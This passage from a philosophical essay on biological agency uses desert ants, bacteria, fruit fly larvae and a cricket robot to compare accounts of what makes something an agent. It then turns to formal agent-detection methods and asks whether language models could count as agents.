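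Someone who knew only about the stride integrator, which measures how far an ant has gone, would have no reason to expect an ant with food to set off towards the nest, or to pace back and forth when it arrives. Other mechanisms presumably explain these behaviours. All these mechanisms help get the ant home.

We also need to mention the goal, or something like it, to say that the ants on stilts made a mistake. They turned round at 15.30 metres instead of 10.20, which is an overshoot only because the nest was ten metres away and they were trying to reach it.

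De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble argue that mechanistic explanations in general depend on descriptions of what a creature is doing. Their example is a simulated creature that Randall Beer evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer analysed its workings in mathematical detail and questioned whether he needed to speak of it as representing anything. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble reply that the analysis is interesting only as an account of how the creature tells circles from diamonds. Without that description, they argue, nobody would know which features of its surroundings to include in the analysis.

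The history of the ant experiment gives them some support. Dhein, in *How Ants Can Help Solve the Mystery of Intentionality*, notes that biologists asked how ants get information about distance. Dhein thinks this question guided them towards measures that would work almost anywhere, such as energy, passing scenery and steps. So thinking about what the ant needed to know seems to have helped biologists find the mechanism.

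But a description can help people discover a mechanism without being part of the final explanation. Bourrat and Barron defend a moderate view along these lines. They think explanations by goals are often useful shorthand and a good source of hypotheses, but that biologists could in principle replace them with step-by-step accounts. A full explanation of how a heart works would take a book, whereas "the heart is for pumping blood" is often all we need. The shorthand can also mislead, as when biologists thought that a worker bee's role was to serve her queen, which hid how much workers collectively control the queen.

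Bourrat and Barron are probably right that a long enough mechanistic account could predict everything the ant does, but the second claim of the exclusion argument is still too strong. Describing the ant as going home shows what many different movements have in common, which a list of their causes does not. This description would be redundant only if we just wanted to explain each movement separately.

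### Does agency have to explain anything?

Someone could accept the second claim and still reject the third. The science writer Philip Ball takes roughly this position in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, where he argues that agency is one of the things that mechanisms produce, so it is not a rival to mechanistic explanation. We can describe photosynthesis as light absorption followed by the movement of electrons and the splitting of water, but nobody concludes from this that photosynthesis doesn't exist.

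This is a strong objection to the third claim. Desmond and Huneman mention, in passing, the view that agency is real even though explanations could do without it, and dismiss it with Ockham's razor. The razor is more useful for deciding whether to believe in something we have no other evidence for, such as a ninth planet that would explain a wobble in another planet's orbit, than in something we can already observe. If agency is a certain way of behaving and being organised, then explaining how an ant comes to behave and be organised that way cannot show that it lacks agency.

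Desmond and Huneman prefer a view they take from Immanuel Kant. They think that biology cannot do without the concept of agency, but that agency isn't a feature of the world in the way that mass is. They argue that because we are rational agents, we can't avoid seeing organisms as agents too. This would explain why biologists keep using the concept, but it gives little help in deciding whether the ant is an agent. If we would see agency in the ant whatever it was like, our seeing it is no evidence that the ant is an agent.

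Fulda demands more from agency than Ball does, proposing in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that a satisfactory account should show both where agency fits among causes and why explanations cannot do without it. The biologists James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne think nobody has met a demand of this kind. Their paper *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025) criticises the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain, and calls this a concept without a research programme.

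Their first complaint is about goals. If a goal is just a state that a system reliably reaches from many starting points, then death and staying close to the ground are goals of every animal. If we instead infer an organism's goal from what it does, the goal cannot explain that behaviour. They think natural selection offers the only good solution for simple organisms. A bacterium swims towards food because bacteria that did so in the past left more descendants, and in their view this is all its "goal" amounts to.

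They also doubt that we can test whether a whole organism causes anything, because an experimenter can change a part of a yeast cell and see what happens, but can't change the whole cell without changing its parts. They don't think that choosing between several possible behaviours shows agency either. Some biologists say the bacterium *E. coli* makes a decision when it switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose, but a heated layer of liquid can also switch between patterns of flow, which nobody calls a decision.

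Finally, they suggest that people see agency in bacteria because people see it everywhere. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and most of them described the shapes as chasing or helping one another. Ball replies that the viewers had detected real agency, because Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to suggest a story, but had wrongly attributed it to the shapes. This is a clever point, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular bacterium has agency of its own or only appears to, as the triangles did.

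DiFrisco and Gawne make a good case against treating agency as an extra cause that takes over where mechanisms stop. In their example, a biologist who says that a wound healed because the organism has agency and wanted to heal hasn't explained which molecules were involved or why some wounds do not heal. But Ball doesn't treat agency as an extra cause, and he agrees with them that agency needs a mechanism.

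The argument about whole organisms is weaker. We cannot change the temperature of a gas without changing the motion of its molecules, but we can still test whether raising its temperature raises its pressure. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that experimenters can change an organism's properties, such as its temperature. Hunger is also a property of the whole animal, and Loeb changed it by letting his caterpillars eat.

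Natural selection also doesn't fully explain goals. Ball points out that hunger evolved because it helps animals survive, but this does not explain how hunger works or what a hungry animal will do next. Selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular hare turned left. Calling the hare an agent doesn't explain the turn either. Ball hopes that a theory of agency will one day explain how animals combine their needs, memories and surroundings when they act, but this is still mostly a hope. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) shares some of the critics' concern and warns that talk of agency could derail the study of mechanisms.

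The experiment with ants on stilts partly answers the complaint about goals. DiFrisco and Gawne say that goals must have some detectable connection with the organism besides the outcome of its behaviour. The experiment shows that the place where an ant searches depends on the strides it took on the way out. This is evidence that the ants on stilts were trying to return to where they started, although we might say they were aiming for a spot five metres beyond the nest if we went only by where they ended up.

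DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all this and say that the researchers had found a mechanism that natural selection shaped for getting ants home. That description is correct, but it also contains most of what Ball means by agency. In this case, the two sides seem to disagree only about whether "agent" is a helpful word for an animal with such a mechanism. Judging by the ant research, the idea of a goal has been more useful to biologists than the word "agent", which has not yet led them to an experiment they could not have thought of without it.

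### Computing without a mind

Some philosophers infer that insects have minds from their ability to do complicated calculations, such as path integration. Others reply that these calculations do not require a psychological explanation. A Mars rover can keep track of its position and steer around rocks for a while without instructions from Earth, and engineers explain this without mentioning beliefs or desires. On this view, we can explain an insect's abilities at the level of computation, which is more abstract than neurons but does not involve a mind.

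To explain why the desert ants on stilts walked too far, we need to know that they store something that depends on the strides they have taken, and that they use it to decide when to search. We do not need to suppose that an ant thinks "I have ten metres to go", because information about distance can guide the ant without being a thought, just as a car's odometer can be wrong without the car having a false belief.

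On this view, we don't have to describe ants either as masses of molecules or as little people. But the view cannot show that insects have no minds, because human beings also compute. If a computational explanation of someone's walk home ruled out beliefs, we would face the same problem as with Malcolm's man on the ladder. To show that the ant has no mind, we would have to say what a mind requires besides computation and show that the ant lacks it. One suggestion is that a thinker must be able to recombine its thoughts freely. Someone who can think that the nest is near and the food is far can also think that the food is near and the nest is far. An ant that can use a measure of distance only to get home might not meet this requirement.

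If that is right, the ant has no beliefs or desires in the full sense, and people who think that all agents need them will say that it is not an agent. Their reason would be a limit on what the ant can do with its information. It could not be that the ant's nervous system is a mechanism, because a human being's nervous system is one too.

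## What a simple organism must do to count as an agent

An ant without beliefs or desires in the full sense may still be an agent, if agency takes something less. Several philosophers and biologists have tried to say what that is. They agree that a mechanism can be an agent but disagree about which mechanisms are, so it is useful to try their conditions on the same five cases:

- a bacterium that swims towards food
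- an ant scout that turns left in a strange nest because of its bias
- an ant that walks home
- an ant that the wind carries off
- a thermostat that switches the heating on when the room gets cold

### Movements that the animal guides

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt used his scuttling spider to oppose the usual theory, which holds that a movement is an action if the right desires and beliefs cause it. One of Donald Davidson's examples shows what is wrong with that theory. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on her rope and knows that loosening her grip would do it. The thought unnerves her so much that her hands give way. Her desire and belief caused the movement, but she did not let go on purpose. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that such cases trouble us because the climber has lost control, which the theory leaves out.

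Frankfurt therefore asked whether the agent guides the movement while it is going on. He called behaviour purposive when an independent mechanism is ready to adjust the behaviour's course to compensate for interference. Purposive behaviour is action when it is guided by the agent rather than by some mechanism that we cannot identify with the agent. The adjustments need never happen. A driver coasting downhill who likes his speed may not touch the brake, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to step in.

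An ant walking home passes this test because it goes round obstacles. Setiya's reflex kick fails because, if someone holds the leg down, the reflex doesn't adjust to get round the hand. Frankfurt's definition is therefore stricter than his contrast between the two spiders suggests.

Frankfurt's pupil example is a bigger problem for his definition. Our pupils widen as the light fades and keep adjusting as it changes, yet nobody thinks that we perform this movement. Frankfurt says this is because the mechanism responsible is not the person. But nerves and muscles move both the pupils and the legs, and his definition doesn't explain why one mechanism counts as the animal and the other only as part of it. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) also identifies problems in later versions of his theory.

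Frankfurt could not solve this by appealing to intentions, because he thought the contrast between acting and being moved is the same in spiders as in people. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out his reasoning: spiders have no intentions, so the contrast cannot consist in having them, either in spiders or in people. One could question whether spiders lack intentions, as another lecture, *Mind and Reality*, suggests, and the hunting of *Portia* spiders gives some reason to. One could also accept that people and spiders share a basic kind of action but hold that people are capable of a further kind that requires intentions.

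In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), Tyler Burge defines primitive agency as functional, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central behavioural capacities rather than from a subsystem. This definition includes a paramecium's swimming but excludes the widening of a pupil. Burge wanted to show that action is more basic than perception or thought, so he does not require the organism to represent anything.

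Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, objects that this account is trivial because no evidence could refute it. If "central behavioural capacities" are capacities that a central nervous system unifies, the paramecium is not an agent after all. If the cell's nucleus unifies them, bacteria are excluded, because they have no nucleus. If they are whatever makes the organism behave as a whole, the condition repeats what it was supposed to explain.

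The objection has less force for insects. A headless fly can clean its bent bristles with coordinated, useful movements, but it lacks the part of the nervous system that combines its compass, its sense of smell and its goal. This gives Burge a reason to deny that the whole fly is acting, and experiments can show how much of a fly's behaviour survives the loss of its head.

### Norms that belong to the organism

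Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions. An agent must

1. mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, as a cell does by building its membrane,
2. be a source of activity, so that it changes its dealings with its surroundings and does not merely undergo them, and
3. do so by a norm of its own, so that what it does can succeed or fail for the agent itself.

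In the simplest organisms, the norm comes from the need to stay alive. Each condition excludes a case that most people would not count as agency. An ant blown away by the wind is an individual but not the source of its flight, and a convulsion comes from within a person but does not aim at anything. A thermostat doesn't build or repair itself, and nothing is at stake for it if the room stays cold.

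Tying the norm to survival makes some behaviour hard to classify. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, yet stinging looks as much like an action as anything else a bee does. One reply is that an animal can have norms besides survival, and Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno argue elsewhere that a nervous system makes this possible. This is better than saying that the norm belongs to the colony, because then the bee would not be acting by a norm of its own. But if we allow norms besides survival, we can no longer identify an animal's norms just from what it needs to survive, so we need another way to tell which ones it has.

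Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, also start from self-maintenance but describe the machinery in more detail. They distinguish production mechanisms, which build, fuel and move the organism, from control mechanisms, which determine when and how those mechanisms run. A control mechanism makes a decision when it measures conditions, evaluates the alternatives by a norm built into it, and selects one. The norm belongs to the organism because the organism builds the control mechanism and depends on it to stay alive.

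The bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows how this can happen without neurons. It swims with five to ten rotating filaments called flagella, and finds food as follows:

1. Receptors near its surface bind molecules from the water.
2. They change how many molecules of a protein called CheY carry a phosphate group.
3. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forwards. CheY with phosphate makes a motor turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart, and the cell tumbles into a new, random direction.
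4. When food is increasing, less CheY carries phosphate, so the cell swims on for longer before it tumbles.
5. Other proteins keep resetting the receptors to the recent concentration, so the cell responds to the change rather than to the level.

The cell drifts towards the food because its runs in that direction last longer, though it never turns towards it. Bechtel and Bich deny that this is just a reflex. The response also depends on the cell's energy supply and on the presence of other bacteria, so the same measurement can lead the cell to select different actions.

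Bechtel and Bich see decisions almost everywhere. Their simplest example is an enzyme that speeds up or slows down a reaction when a particular molecule binds to it. If that is a decision, an animal makes huge numbers of them while digesting a meal. Severs and Wang (2025), in *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, warn that using the word so broadly can lump simple reflexes together with more interesting behaviour. Bechtel and Bich use it broadly because they think living things have many controllers with none in charge. But this makes it harder to tell when the organism has decided, rather than one of its parts. Their account seems better as a description of how organisms manage to act than as a test of which movements are actions.

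### Control from the inside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea locate agency in a system's structure, and the system need not be alive. They think all goal-directed behaviour involves a field, which is a larger structure that surrounds a smaller thing and directs it. For a dung beetle, light from the sky is a field. The beetle needs the light to walk in a straight line away from the dung pile before other beetles steal its ball, and it gets lost if a shield over its head blocks the light. Babcock and McShea attribute a little goal-directedness even to a stone falling down a well.

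A system is an agent only if the field and what it directs are both inside that system. A rip current that carries a swimmer away from the shore directs her from outside. When another swimmer heads out to escape some noisy children, her wish for quiet directs her muscles from within. Babcock and McShea suppose that this wish is a large pattern of brain activity. Agency comes in degrees. A system has more of it if its controls are nested in more levels, and if it has more of these nested arrangements side by side, as the beetle has for light, obstacles and smells. A hurricane has a little agency, because its rotation shapes the eye within it.

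They define control modestly, following Dennett and the psychologist B. F. Skinner: A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. This separates control from determinism. In a deterministic world, a woman who throws dice determines the result but does not control it, so she is not an agent with respect to it.

Babcock and McShea's view implies that a bacterium with no food gradient has more agency than one moving towards food, although the first will starve. It also implies that a beetle gains agency when an experimenter covers its eyes. They accept both implications and reply that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency.

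But the paper's own dice example counts against its measure of agency. The woman controls her hand but not the dice. Similarly, the blindfolded beetle still controls its legs but no longer controls whether it gets away from the pile, so it should have less agency than before with respect to leaving the pile. The measure seems to track independence from the surroundings, and an animal often needs to depend on its surroundings to get anything done.

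### Goals that pull in different directions

In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond (2023) argues that an organism must do more than pursue a goal to count as an agent. For a behaviour to be its own, the organism must weigh several goals and come to a decision, and nothing must have settled the outcome in advance. If natural selection has equipped the organism with a response to each kind of stimulus, then in his view selection has already determined what it will do, much as a designer has for a robot lawnmower.

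Desmond gives the example of a gazelle that is grazing as a lion approaches. Its inherited tendencies to feed and to flee conflict, and for a moment neither is stronger. The gazelle may move a little way off to see whether the lion follows, and then run or go back to grazing. Desmond compares this to symmetry breaking in physics, as when a piece of hot iron cools and the atoms in each region line up in one direction although nothing favoured that direction. A rock balanced on a cliff edge also falls one way or the other, but the wind determines which way, whereas the gazelle does something to settle the matter itself.

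On this view, agency belongs to individual behaviours rather than to kinds of animal. Desmond does not decide whether *E. coli* ever shows it. Conflicting signals can make a bacterium pause, but an arrangement of receptors that selection has already tuned may end the pause.

It is hard to say how much of an animal's behaviour natural selection has already settled. Suppose gazelles inherit a rule for weighing hunger against the distance of a lion. Selection has fixed the rule, but it could not have fixed what a particular gazelle does, because that also depends on how hungry the gazelle is and where the lion is. If fixing the rule counts as deciding, the gazelle decides nothing. If it does not, an ant that follows an inherited rule for getting home also does something that selection left open, since none of its ancestors made this particular trip. Desmond needs a standard between these two,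 and it is hard to see what evidence would show that an animal meets it.

Competing needs are also central for Pollon, who argues that even very simple organisms head for the best overall place to be, given several, often conflicting, features of their surroundings. He proposes this as the basic form of agency, an evolutionary category comparable to camouflage. An organism could presumably qualify as an agent by weighing its needs according to an inherited rule.

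### Why the accounts disagree

The table shows what each account implies about the five cases. Some verdicts are the philosophers' own, and the rest come from applying their conditions.

| Account | Bacterium near food | Ant turning left by bias | Ant walking home | Ant in the wind | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | It guides its walking, but perhaps not the lean to the left | Yes | No | It makes adjustments, but it is unclear that anything counts as the agent |
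| Burge | Probably | Yes, if the bias has a function | Yes | No | No |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the bias serves the ant | Yes | No | No |
| Babcock and McShea | Some agency, less than away from food | Perhaps more than on the way home | A fair amount | Hardly any over where it goes | Very little |
| Bechtel and Bich | Yes | Only if something the ant measures can alter the turn | Yes | No | No |
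| Desmond | Undecided | Probably not | Only if it has to weigh other goals | No | No |

Every account excludes, or nearly excludes, the ant in the wind, so that case cannot help us choose among them. The scout ant that turns left is more useful. Babcock and McShea look for internal control, and a bias in the ant's brain is clearly internal. An ant walking home takes direction from the sky, so on their view it has lost some of its agency. Frankfurt's test would be whether the scout corrects its course when nudged to the right. If it doesn't, it was guiding its walk but not its turn to the left, much as people who try to walk straight in fog may drift to one side. Experimenters could test this by moving a wall while the scout is turning.

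Desmond differs from nearly everyone else on the ant walking home. Frankfurt contrasts what an animal does with what other things do to it, whereas Desmond contrasts what an animal decides with what natural selection has determined. The same ant could therefore be an agent in Frankfurt's sense but not in Desmond's, without either of them being wrong about ants. But if Desmond is right that explanations by selection compete with explanations by agency, the disagreement is about more than words. Ball's example of the fox and the hare suggests that the two kinds of explanation do not compete.

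Many accounts of agency require life or self-maintenance because it is otherwise difficult to exclude devices that correct their output, such as thermostats. Whether a goal that a designer supplied could ever count as a machine's own is a separate question.

### When the outcome is no longer worth having

An animal can satisfy most of these conditions without expecting anything from what it does. Psychologists have a test for this expectation. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of the rats ill after they ate pellets away from the lever. When these rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, they pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets. Because they had never become ill after pressing, a simple habit of pressing at the sight of the lever would not have weakened, so the rats had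 evidently been pressing to get the sugar.

Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel tried a version of this test on fruit fly larvae in *Outcome expectations drive learned behaviour in larval Drosophila* (2006). They gave larvae two smells in turn, one with a taste and the other without. For half the larvae they swapped the smells, so any difference between the groups had to come from learning rather than an inborn liking for one smell. The larvae then chose between the smells, either on a plain dish or on one that contained the training taste.

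| Taste during training | Plain test dish | Test dish with the same taste |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | The larvae approached the smell | No learned response |
| Bitter quinine or strong salt | No learned response | The larvae avoided the smell |

Gerber and Hendel concluded that larvae act on a memory only when doing so is likely to improve their situation. A larva already on sugar has nothing to gain by looking for it, and a larva on a plain dish has no bitter taste to escape. Two simpler explanations each fit only half the results. If a taste in the dish distracted the larvae, quinine should not have produced a response that was absent without it. If larvae remembered best under the conditions of their training, sugar in the dish should have helped them respond, but it stopped them from responding.

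The rats had learned what their own pressing brought, whereas a larva could pass this test after learning only that a smell goes with sugar. The result is therefore good evidence that larvae expect an outcome, but weaker evidence that they know what their own movements will achieve. The heat-beam experiments, in which flies learn which of their own turns bring heat, might allow a better test. An experimenter could train a fly to avoid those turns, chill it until warmth was welcome, and see whether it then made those turns.

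Later experiments suggested that the larvae's expectation was more specific. Michael Schleyer and colleagues reported in 2015 that larvae on sugar still searched for an amino acid they had learned to expect from a smell, so a pleasant taste does not simply stop all searching. This result goes further than Loeb's observation that well-fed caterpillars ignore light, which a general loss of drive could explain.

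Makoto Mizunami and colleagues found in 2019 that extended training can make crickets insensitive to the value of an outcome. They taught thirsty crickets that a smell meant water, and then let them drink their fill. After a little training, the crickets no longer responded to the smell, but after a lot of training they still did. Rats and people can become insensitive in the same way, as when someone drives to their old office on a day off. The driver is still acting, so passing this test is not necessary for agency. The test shows whether an expected outcome currently controls an action.

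A larva that passes the test could still work entirely by mechanism. Passing rules out a mechanism in which the smell triggers crawling regardless of what the larva stands to gain. It favours one in which part of the nervous system stores what came with the smell and another part compares that with what the larva is tasting now.

Schleyer's group found a likely component in 2020, a neuron called DAN-i1 that releases dopamine. When the researchers used light to activate it while larvae smelled something, the larvae learned to search for that smell, but they stopped searching if the researchers activated it again during the test. Activating one neuron could therefore do much of what sugar does, both in teaching the larvae to search and in ending the search. Researchers had reason to look for such a neuron mainly because whether a larva crawls towards the smell depends on whether it already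 has sugar.

### Too many agents or too few?

One objection to the weaker conditions is that they count things as agents that are not. Babcock and McShea attribute a little agency to a hurricane, and Bechtel and Bich hold that enzymes make decisions. One reply is that agency comes in degrees, so a hurricane can have a tiny amount of it, just as an electron has a tiny amount of mass. This works only if the scale measures agency, and a scale on which blindfolding a beetle raises its score probably does not. A more promising reply is to combine conditions. Requiring that the organism maintain itself excludes designed devices such as thermostats, and requiring that the behaviour belong to the whole organism excludes enzymes. Hurricanes are harder to exclude, since they draw in the energy that keeps them going. The best reason to exclude them may be that they do nothing to correct their course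 when it leads them to cold water.

Stronger conditions exclude too much. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the mental states that produce actions, which implies that a baby reaching for a rattle has not acted. The baby would also fail Descartes's tests and, if determinism is true, Steward and Mitchell's requirement that the future be open.

Even the outcome test may be too strict for small children. Ulrike Klossek and colleagues (2008) taught children to touch pictures on a screen to see video clips, then bored them with one of the clips by showing it repeatedly. Older children mostly stopped touching the picture for that clip, but the researchers found no clear sign of this in those under two. Fly larvae are surely not more capable agents than toddlers. But experiments on such different animals are hard to compare, and a toddler may enjoy touching the picture whichever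 clip it plays.

Some philosophers therefore keep the demand for reasons or knowledge but make it easier to meet. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can act for reasons of which it has no concept. It must be able to pursue the same end by different means, so that if one way fails, it can try another. The baby would pass this test, and perhaps so would the wasp that carried her caterpillar round a wall. Setiya describes an ant that might know it is moving a grain of sand without knowing that it does so to build a nest. He thinks this knowledge might make the movement intentional even though the ant does not act for a reason. If so, there are at least two demanding kinds of agency, and an animal could have one without the other.

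Bacteria pose a similar problem for the view that all agency involves cognition. According to Fulda, anyone who holds this view must treat bacteria either as mere automata, which underrates how well they adapt to their circumstances, or as full thinkers, which they are not. He proposes instead that basic agency is an organism's capacity to respond to what its surroundings offer, and that this does not require cognition.

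### Are insects the standard case?

Most participants in these disputes start with adult human action and ask how much of it can be taken away before something no longer counts as an agent. *Why people are atypical agents* (2002) instead proposes treating simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects, as the standard agents. People would then be agents only by extension, as countries and companies are. The paper argues that this would let us apply the concept of agency more consistently.

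A person's aims can be as hard to identify as those of a country whose ministries disagree. Someone may want to finish a report and want to go to bed, yet end up reading the news until two in the morning. It is usually much easier to say what a foraging ant is doing. The proposal also reverses the burden of proof, because we would no longer have to ask whether ants are enough like us to be agents.

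But insects are not simple enough to support the proposal that they are the standard case of agency. Baerends's wasps had moods that changed what they did with a caterpillar, and Mizunami's crickets did the same thing for different reasons depending on how much they had practiced. If simplicity and feedback made something a standard case, a thermostat would be a better one than an insect. We prefer the insect because it moves as a whole, changes its methods when they fail and has something to lose, but a small child does all of this too. An ant walking home is therefore a good example of an agent, and we can use it without deciding that people are the odd case.

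## Applying the same questions to artificial systems

If an ant is an agent because of how it finds its way home, a machine that steers in the same way should be an agent too. Webb (2019), in *The minds of insects*, describes a useful test case. She builds robots to test ideas about insects, and one of them finds the source of a sound in the way that a female cricket seems to find a singing male:

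1. The cricket's ears are on her front legs, and a tube connects them. Because of this tube, the ears respond differently depending on where a sound comes from, and the difference is greatest at the pitch of the male's song.
2. The auditory neurons on the side nearer the male fire slightly earlier than those on the other side.
3. A neuron compares the two times, and the cricket turns towards the side that fired first.

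The female cricket compares whether the left or right signal comes first. This comparison works properly only if the song has the right rhythm, so she needs little extra machinery to tell a male of her own species from other noises. The robot makes the same comparison and turns left when the left signal comes first.

As the simulated flies showed, lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works as the animal does. But if the robot does work as the cricket does, and steering towards the song makes the cricket an agent, then the robot is an agent too. Anyone who denies this has to identify something else about the cricket that makes it an agent and that the robot lacks.

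The cricket may respond differently when it turns itself than when something else turns it. This difference mattered when Webb's group gave the robot a reflex that many animals have. If everything in view sweeps to one side, the animal has probably drifted off course, and the reflex turns it back. But whenever the robot turned left towards the sound, the scene swept to the right and the reflex turned the robot right again, so it kept a straight course and couldn't track down the sound. The group fixed this by making the robot predict how the scene would move when it turned and cancel that part of the signal, much as von Holst and Mittelstaedt had concluded that hoverflies do. Researchers have since found a similar mechanism in fruit flies. When a tethered fly tries to turn, the neurons that detect this sweeping motion receive an internal signal of about the right size to cancel the response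 the turn would cause.

With this addition, the robot corrects its course when something pushes it but not when it turns on its own. It therefore responds differently to moving and to being moved, the contrast Frankfurt illustrated with his two spiders. So this difference in response can't be what distinguishes the cricket from the robot.

The cricket still differs from the robot in other ways. She also eats and escapes from predators, she grew her own body, she will die if things go badly, and she may feel something. An engineer could give the robot more abilities, but the last three differences are harder to remove, and people who deny that machines can be agents usually rely on one of them.

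### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set such differences aside and look only at behaviour. They compare two descriptions of a system. On one, it is a device, and a rule links its inputs directly to its outputs. On the other, it is an agent, which has a goal and mostly does whatever would best achieve it. An observer works out how probable the system's movements would be under each description and then applies Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

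P(agent | *y*, *x*) = *p* *M*_agent(*y* | *x*) / (*p* *M*_agent(*y* | *x*) + (1 − *p*) *M*_device(*y* | *x*))

Here *y* is the series of movements, *x* is what the system sensed, and *p* is the prior probability of an agent, meaning how likely the observer thought this was before watching. *M*_agent is an average over possible goals:

*M*_agent(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*ᵤ *π*ᵤ(*y* | *x*)

where *w*ᵤ is the prior probability of the goal *u*, and *π*ᵤ is the probability that something pursuing *u* would move in this way. *M*_device is a similar average over rules.

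Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. The possible devices could respond only to what was directly in front of the triangle and to its last move. In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of that path was e^(−11.31), or about 12 in a million, if the triangle was an agent, and e^(−18.16), or about 13 in a billion, if it was a device. The path was therefore about 940 times more probable for an agent. Orseau and colleagues set *p* at one half, so the probability that the triangle was an agent was 940/941, or 99.9 per cent. If they had expected only one triangle in a hundred to be an agent, the probability would have been about 90 per cent.

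The table gives the exponents for four runs without their minus signs, so a lower score means a better description.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

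The random run shows a weakness in the method. Giving each of the four directions a one-in-four chance at every step would score 138.6, better than either description. But the method has to divide 100 per cent between the two descriptions, and it gives 92 per cent to the device description.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. If the observer allows for changes of goal, the agent score is 30.3 and the device score is 64.5. Assuming a single goal raises the agent score to 92.1, so the triangle counts as a device.

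This method can classify a system as an agent even if the system doesn't plan. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, includes a network that can pick good moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary settings, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win", is very short. The method classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although one could say it wanted to avoid walls. An ant scout that keeps to its wall would probably count as a device too.

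A further difficulty arises if the observer considers every possible rule. One such rule is "work out the quickest way to the balloon and take the next step", and a device that follows it behaves just like an agent that wants the balloon. Describing it as a device then makes the description longer only by the instructions for working out routes, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the observer could also penalise descriptions that take a long time to compute.

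None of this distinguishes the cricket from the robot, because they get the same score if they make the same movements in response to the same sounds.

### Many descriptions of one system

An observer of a real animal has no list of four possible goals to choose from. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that any system can be described as behaving exactly as it should, if we can freely choose its goal and its beliefs about its surroundings. For example, we could say that a stone rolling down a hill believes any other path would ruin its only chance of success. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say their work calls into question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

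This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a system is an agent if some goal fits what it does. It is less serious for Orseau and colleagues, because in the general version of their theory a goal that takes *ℓ* bits to state can have a prior probability of about 2^(−*ℓ*). The goal of making exactly the hundred moves that a triangle made takes about 200 bits to state, since each move is one of four. "Reach the magenta balloon" is much shorter and fits paths from anywhere on the grid. McGregor and colleagues agree that the stone's supposed belief would hardly ever be a useful explanation, and that their framework does not yet include a way to decide which descriptions are better. They suspect the answer involves limits on what a system can remember and compute.

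Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a stricter test that looks inside the system. A POMDP is a problem in which one has to act without seeing the whole situation. The observer assigns a belief *ψ*(*m*) to each internal state *m* of a machine and then checks two things. When the machine senses something, its state must change so that the belief changes as Bayes's theorem requires. And its output *ω*(*m*) must be the best action for something with that belief and a particular goal:

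*ω*(*m*) = *π**(*ψ*(*m*))

where *π** is the rule that gives the best action for each belief.

In one example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. The machine does one thing when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. We can read the number as the machine's confidence that something it cannot observe is in the first of two conditions. With suitable rewards, a rational agent would switch actions at exactly 0.1188.

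For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is a system together with a reading of this kind. The beliefs need not be true, only consistent, and one system can have several readings. Agency is still not entirely up to the observer, because experiments can settle some choices between readings. If we can't tell whether an ant wants to reach its nest or the place where its walk began, we can move the nest and see where the ant goes. No experiment could settle whether the ant wants to be at its nest or wants not to be away from it, because we would expect the same behaviour either way. But we can say that the ant is heading home without choosing between these two descriptions.

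### Reading every weight

A language model is a network of artificial neurons that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly the neurons affect one another. Companies call a language model an "AI agent" when they let its output control something else, such as a web browser, but this name doesn't settle whether it is an agent in any sense that philosophers care about.

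Language models are an extreme case of systems that people can predict without understanding. A model's developers can read every weight, record every unit and rerun the same input, none of which anyone can do with a fly. With a copy of the model and the same random numbers, they could predict its output almost perfectly. But they can seldom explain why it produced that output rather than another, because a list of weights, like a connectome, doesn't show how the parts work together.

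Being a mechanism doesn't rule out agency in a language model any more than it does in a fly, though some people argue that it does. The objection that a language model only predicts the next word describes its output, much as "it only moves its legs" describes an ant's, and leaves open whether it is an agent. A language model may still not be an agent, but the reason has to be one that doesn't apply equally to every animal with a nervous system.

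It also makes little difference that the program usually picks words partly at random. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives, not whether it is unpredictable. List adds that we should not expect the algorithms of a system with free will to be indeterministic. On this view, a model could have free will even if it always gave the same answer to the same question.

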